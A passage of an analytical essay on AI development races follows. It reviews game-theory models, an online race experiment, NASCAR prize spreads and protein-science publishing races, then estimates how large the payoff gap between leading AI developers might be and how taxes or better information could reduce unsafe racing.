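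The experiment in *To regulate or not* uses a game that Han and co-authors designed. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps, and in every round each chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe round costs 1 and moves the developer forward one step. An unsafe round costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps. The two also divide a market worth 4 each round in proportion to their speeds, so if only one is safe, it gets 1.6 and its rival gets 2.4. The first to finish wins a final prize of 10,000, which the two split if they tie.

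Unsafe developers may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds they played unsafely. They may also be caught working unsafely in any round, and they then earn nothing from the market in that round.

Han and co-authors model a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, and calculate which behaviour prevails. They do not assume that developers work out their best strategy.

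If the race takes 100 steps, the final prize is worth 100 per step and the market hardly matters. Two safe developers tie, and each earns about 50 per round. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish sooner and each earns 75 per round if there is no setback. So both are better off being safe only if the setback risk for a developer that is always unsafe is above a third. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one earns 150 per round, and the safe one gets almost nothing. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind of rival does better by being unsafe until the risk reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers copy one another and become unsafe, which leaves them all worse off. Han and co-authors call this range the dilemma zone. They find that it grows when more than two developers compete, because it is then more likely that at least one of them is unsafe.

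They conclude that below 33%, regulation would do harm because unsafe work benefits everyone in the race. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

The size of the final prize matters in this game because developers also earn money along the way. The table gives the setback risk above which safe behaviour spreads more easily than unsafe behaviour. These thresholds are new calculations from the payoffs in *To regulate or not*.

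| Final prize per step | Nobody discovers unsafe work | Even chance of discovery in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (a million steps) | 64% | 0% |
| 4 | 73% | 59% |
| 100 (a hundred steps) | 78% | 77% |

In a very long race with an even chance of discovery, safe behaviour spreads at any level of risk, even when both developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and co-authors therefore suggest that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking when the prize is far away.

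A tax that took half of the final prize but none of the market earnings would lower the 59% in the middle row to 47%. It would lower the 77% in the bottom row only to 76%, because the loser would still get almost nothing compared with the winner. A flat tax on all earnings, with a full deduction for the cost of safety, would change none of these figures.

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, developers compete only with the rivals they are connected to. Placing them on a grid, where each has four neighbours, barely changes the results. When a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common at almost every level of risk and speed. Regulators could therefore get most of the benefit by influencing a few central firms. But the simulated populations contain at least 100 developers, so the result may not apply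 to a handful of companies that all compete with one another.

### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game as an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant for "technological supremacy".

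If both players chose SAFE, each earned 1 unit in that round, and if both chose UNSAFE, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and a player who did lost everything they had earned in the game.

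Fernández Domingos and Han set the risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who was always unsafe, and at half that for a player who was unsafe in half of the rounds. They predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players chose UNSAFE 56% of the time in both cases. They also predicted that people's attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose UNSAFE, but they found no such link.

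The rules may explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player is always safe. If the other is unsafe in just one round, they finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize, with a setback risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%. Their expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for a tie between two safe players. A little unsafe play was therefore worth the risk in every version, at least against a rival who did not respond. Fernández Domingos and Han do not make this calculation.

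The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results, and its players chose UNSAFE most often, 64% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the paper's averages and regressions both show that unsafe play was most common at 10%. The risk level may not explain the difference, because the researchers ran the three versions in different months, and 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other differences between players, the effect of the risk level is no longer statistically significant.

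The finding in the title comes from an analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third, for example from a probability of 50% to 57%. This estimate is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate has the opposite sign, so those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless.

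There is better evidence that players copied each other. The odds that a player chose UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. In an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. If the effect is real, it resembles the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut safety step by step in response to each other.

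The prize for winning was 100 units in every version, so the experiment does not test whether a smaller payoff gap makes people more careful. If both players were unsafe for nine rounds, each earned 18 units from the rounds and finished with 118 by winning, 18 by losing or 0 after a setback. The gap between winning and losing was then about 0.85 of the winner's payoff, compared with about 0.92 if both players were always safe. To test the effect of a tax, researchers could keep the risk fixed and pay the runner-up nothing in one version and 80 units in another.

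The game also leaves out the shared danger central to many of the models. A setback for the leader did not hurt the player who was behind, so that player had no reason to hope the leader was being careful.

### Prizes and crashes in motor racing

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied contests in which the prizes did vary, using results from 28 races in the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. They measured the prize spread in each race as the average prize for the top 20 drivers minus the average prize for the other drivers. This spread ranged from about $8,000 to about $21,000.

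After a crash or when debris is on the track, all drivers have to slow down and stop overtaking for several laps. Becker and Huselid used the number of these caution laps, which averaged about 40 per race, as a sign of how much risk drivers were taking. Across all 28 races, they found no link between the prize spread and the number of caution laps.

Becker and Huselid then separated the races with unusually large spreads from the rest. Among these, each extra $1,000 of spread went with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of over 10%. Among the others, each extra $1,000 went with about 5.5 fewer caution laps, perhaps because drivers had more to protect. This pattern would fit the argument that very unequal prizes encourage recklessness, but it depends on only three races with spreads far above the rest. It also becomes much weaker if the data include the Daytona race, which had the largest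 prizes. They advise readers to interpret these results very cautiously.

In motor racing, a larger prize spread should widen the payoff gap, since a bigger purse does not make an injury or a wrecked car worse. Motor racing also resembles an AI race in that one driver's crash can harm others and slows everyone down. But a crash rarely ruins all the competitors, and drivers can see one another's positions throughout the race. Promoters choose the prizes, so races with large spreads may differ in other ways, such as prestige or the type of track.

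The evidence that prizes make drivers faster is stronger. Humphreys and Frick (2019), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, analysed 1,114 NASCAR races from 1975 to 2009 and found higher average speeds in races with larger prize spreads, after accounting for track length and the number of caution periods. This supports the assumption that a larger gap between winning and losing makes competitors try harder, but it doesn't show whether they also become less careful.

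In Becker and Huselid's smaller sample, widening the prize spread has almost no effect on performance once the spread is above average. If AI developers respond the same way, a modest tax on a very large prize would hardly slow them down, because they would already be going almost as fast as they could.

### Racing to publish in biology

Science offers a closer parallel in some respects, because researchers decide how long to keep working before they release a result. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to submit their results to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which measures how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore judge the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

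They used information available before each project started, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations it would attract. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race between teams, an increase of 60%. Scientists finished these projects more than two months faster, and the projects' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

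Quality might drop for promising proteins because they are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. The drop was smaller in these groups, which suggests that competition causes at least part of it. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

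In Hill and Stein's model, scientists also rush more when the winner gets a larger share of the credit than the runner-up. This is close to the claim about the payoff gap, but their data do not test it. The data compare more and less promising projects, and in the model a more promising project raises the reward for both first and second place without making it more unequal. The larger reward attracts more teams, and the extra competition leads everyone to hurry. The study is therefore better evidence for the effect of a larger prize on entry than for the effect of a wider gap. A flat tax that kept some developers out could slow a race of this kind, even if it left the payoff gap unchanged.

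Mistakes in this field are also much easier to repair than an AI disaster. Later teams made up most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat studies have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared winners and losers in 1,611 races in which at least two teams had finished work on the same protein before either result became public. The losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were 20% less likely to publish in one of the ten leading journals. Second place was still worth a good deal, since the losing teams received 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

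If citations are the only reward and a failed project gets none, the payoff gap is 0.21. But the 915 scientists in a survey expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations, which would make the gap 0.59. They also thought there was a 25% chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper, while the rate in the data was about 3%.

People choose how much care to take based on the gap they expect between winning and coming second, and here they expected it to be almost three times its real size. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when two teams don't know their own or each other's capability and the capability range is 1, both teams are fully careful at the real gap of 0.21. At the expected gap of 0.59, the risk of disaster is 15%. If AI developers overestimate the gap to a similar degree, accurate information about how runners-up do could make the race safer without any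 tax.

The gap also depends on who is racing. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 66% of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 47%. If the total number of citations is the same in both cases, the gap is about 0.28 for the little-known laboratory and 0.20 for the well-known one. A new AI company with few customers may likewise have more to lose by coming second than an established one that can sell a slightly worse product to its existing users.

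### How large is the gap among AI developers?

The simplest estimate for AI companies would compare the revenue of the two leading firms. If the runner-up's revenue were 80% of the leader's, and a disaster would leave both with nothing, the gap would be 0.2. But this would be a poor measure of the prize that developers are racing for, because revenue is not profit and several leading developers are not yet profitable. The estimate also assumes that the future market will look like the current one.

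*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the market for AI models as already fairly concentrated and its future as quite uncertain. Being first will be worth little if most customers settle for a cheap model that is good enough, but the gap between winning and losing could be large if one firm comes to dominate.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that first place brings only a small and temporary advantage. The two law professors are writing mainly about competition between the United States and China, but much of their argument applies to companies too:

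- Rivals copy new ideas quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.
- Developers can train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
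- Customers can switch easily, and AI products have few network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it.
- The leading laboratories change places in the rankings from month to month.

Arbel and Tokson don't count these changes or give profit figures, so their argument supports a small gap but doesn't measure it. A change at the top of a ranking also doesn't show how much money the displaced firm lost.

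Frequent changes of leader also mean that the leading firms are close together, which is less reassuring. In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the payoff gap. If copying halves both the payoff gap, from 0.8 to 0.4, and the lead, from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety level stays at 0.25. Easy copying makes the race safer only if it shrinks the payoff gap proportionally more than the lead.

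The main argument for a large gap is that AI may start to improve itself. A developer whose system speeds up its own research could pull further ahead every month until its rivals could not catch up. Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish, and that chips, factories and electricity would limit even a system that could improve itself. They also expect competitors to catch up once their own systems do the same. This reply works if progress slows before the leader can use its advantage, but it is weaker if a lead of a few months is enough for the leader to capture most of the market or find other ways to stop rivals from catching up.

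Even an unlikely decisive lead can account for most of the payoff gap. Suppose that in an ordinary market the winner earns 100 and the runner-up 80, so the gap is 0.2. Now add a 10% chance that the winner's lead is decisive, in which case it earns 1,000 and the runner-up gets nothing. The winner's expected earnings are 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190 and the runner-up's are 0.9 × 80 = 72, so the gap is 0.62. For two teams with a capability range of 1 that know both teams' capabilities, the disaster risk rises from 19% to 49%. If the chance of a decisive lead were 1%, the gap would be 0.27, so people who agree that such a lead is unlikely could still disagree about whether the race is dangerous.

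A progressive tax could target this unlikely outcome. If the government took half of any profit above 200, an ordinary winner would pay nothing, a decisive winner would pay 400, and the gap would fall from 0.62 to 0.52. However, a firm with a decisive lead is also the most able to avoid paying, so developers might not expect the tax to apply when it matters most.

Beliefs about the race may also widen the gap. Arbel and Tokson note that the American government's AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and treats dominance as the goal. They argue that such language can create the race it describes, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat. If companies believe that second place is worthless, they will act as though the gap were close to 1, just as the biologists overestimated the cost of losing.

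CNAS also raises the possibility that a provider could become too big to fail, which would affect its payoff after a disaster. The government could lose some of its power over that company. It might also have to rescue the company after a serious accident, which would widen the gap. CNAS expects government and business customers to care more about safety than individual consumers do, so a developer that sells mainly to them could lose them by cutting corners. The models of Armstrong and colleagues leave out this commercial reason to be careful.

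No dataset measures the three payoffs that determine the gap. Company accounts record past revenue and costs, but not what the owners expect to earn if they come second in an unfinished race. They also don't show how much the people in charge value being first, or how bad a disaster would be for them personally. Rankings of AI systems measure the distance between released products, but the lead in the race models also includes unreleased systems. No dataset records how much time a developer would gain by skipping a particular safety test.

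Researchers could ask about some of these quantities fairly easily. Hill and Stein asked scientists about a hypothetical loss to learn how they see their own races, then compared the answers with what had happened to real losers. Researchers could similarly ask the managers and investors of AI companies what they think second place would be worth, but they could not check the answers against the outcomes of past races, because no race to build very capable AI has finished.
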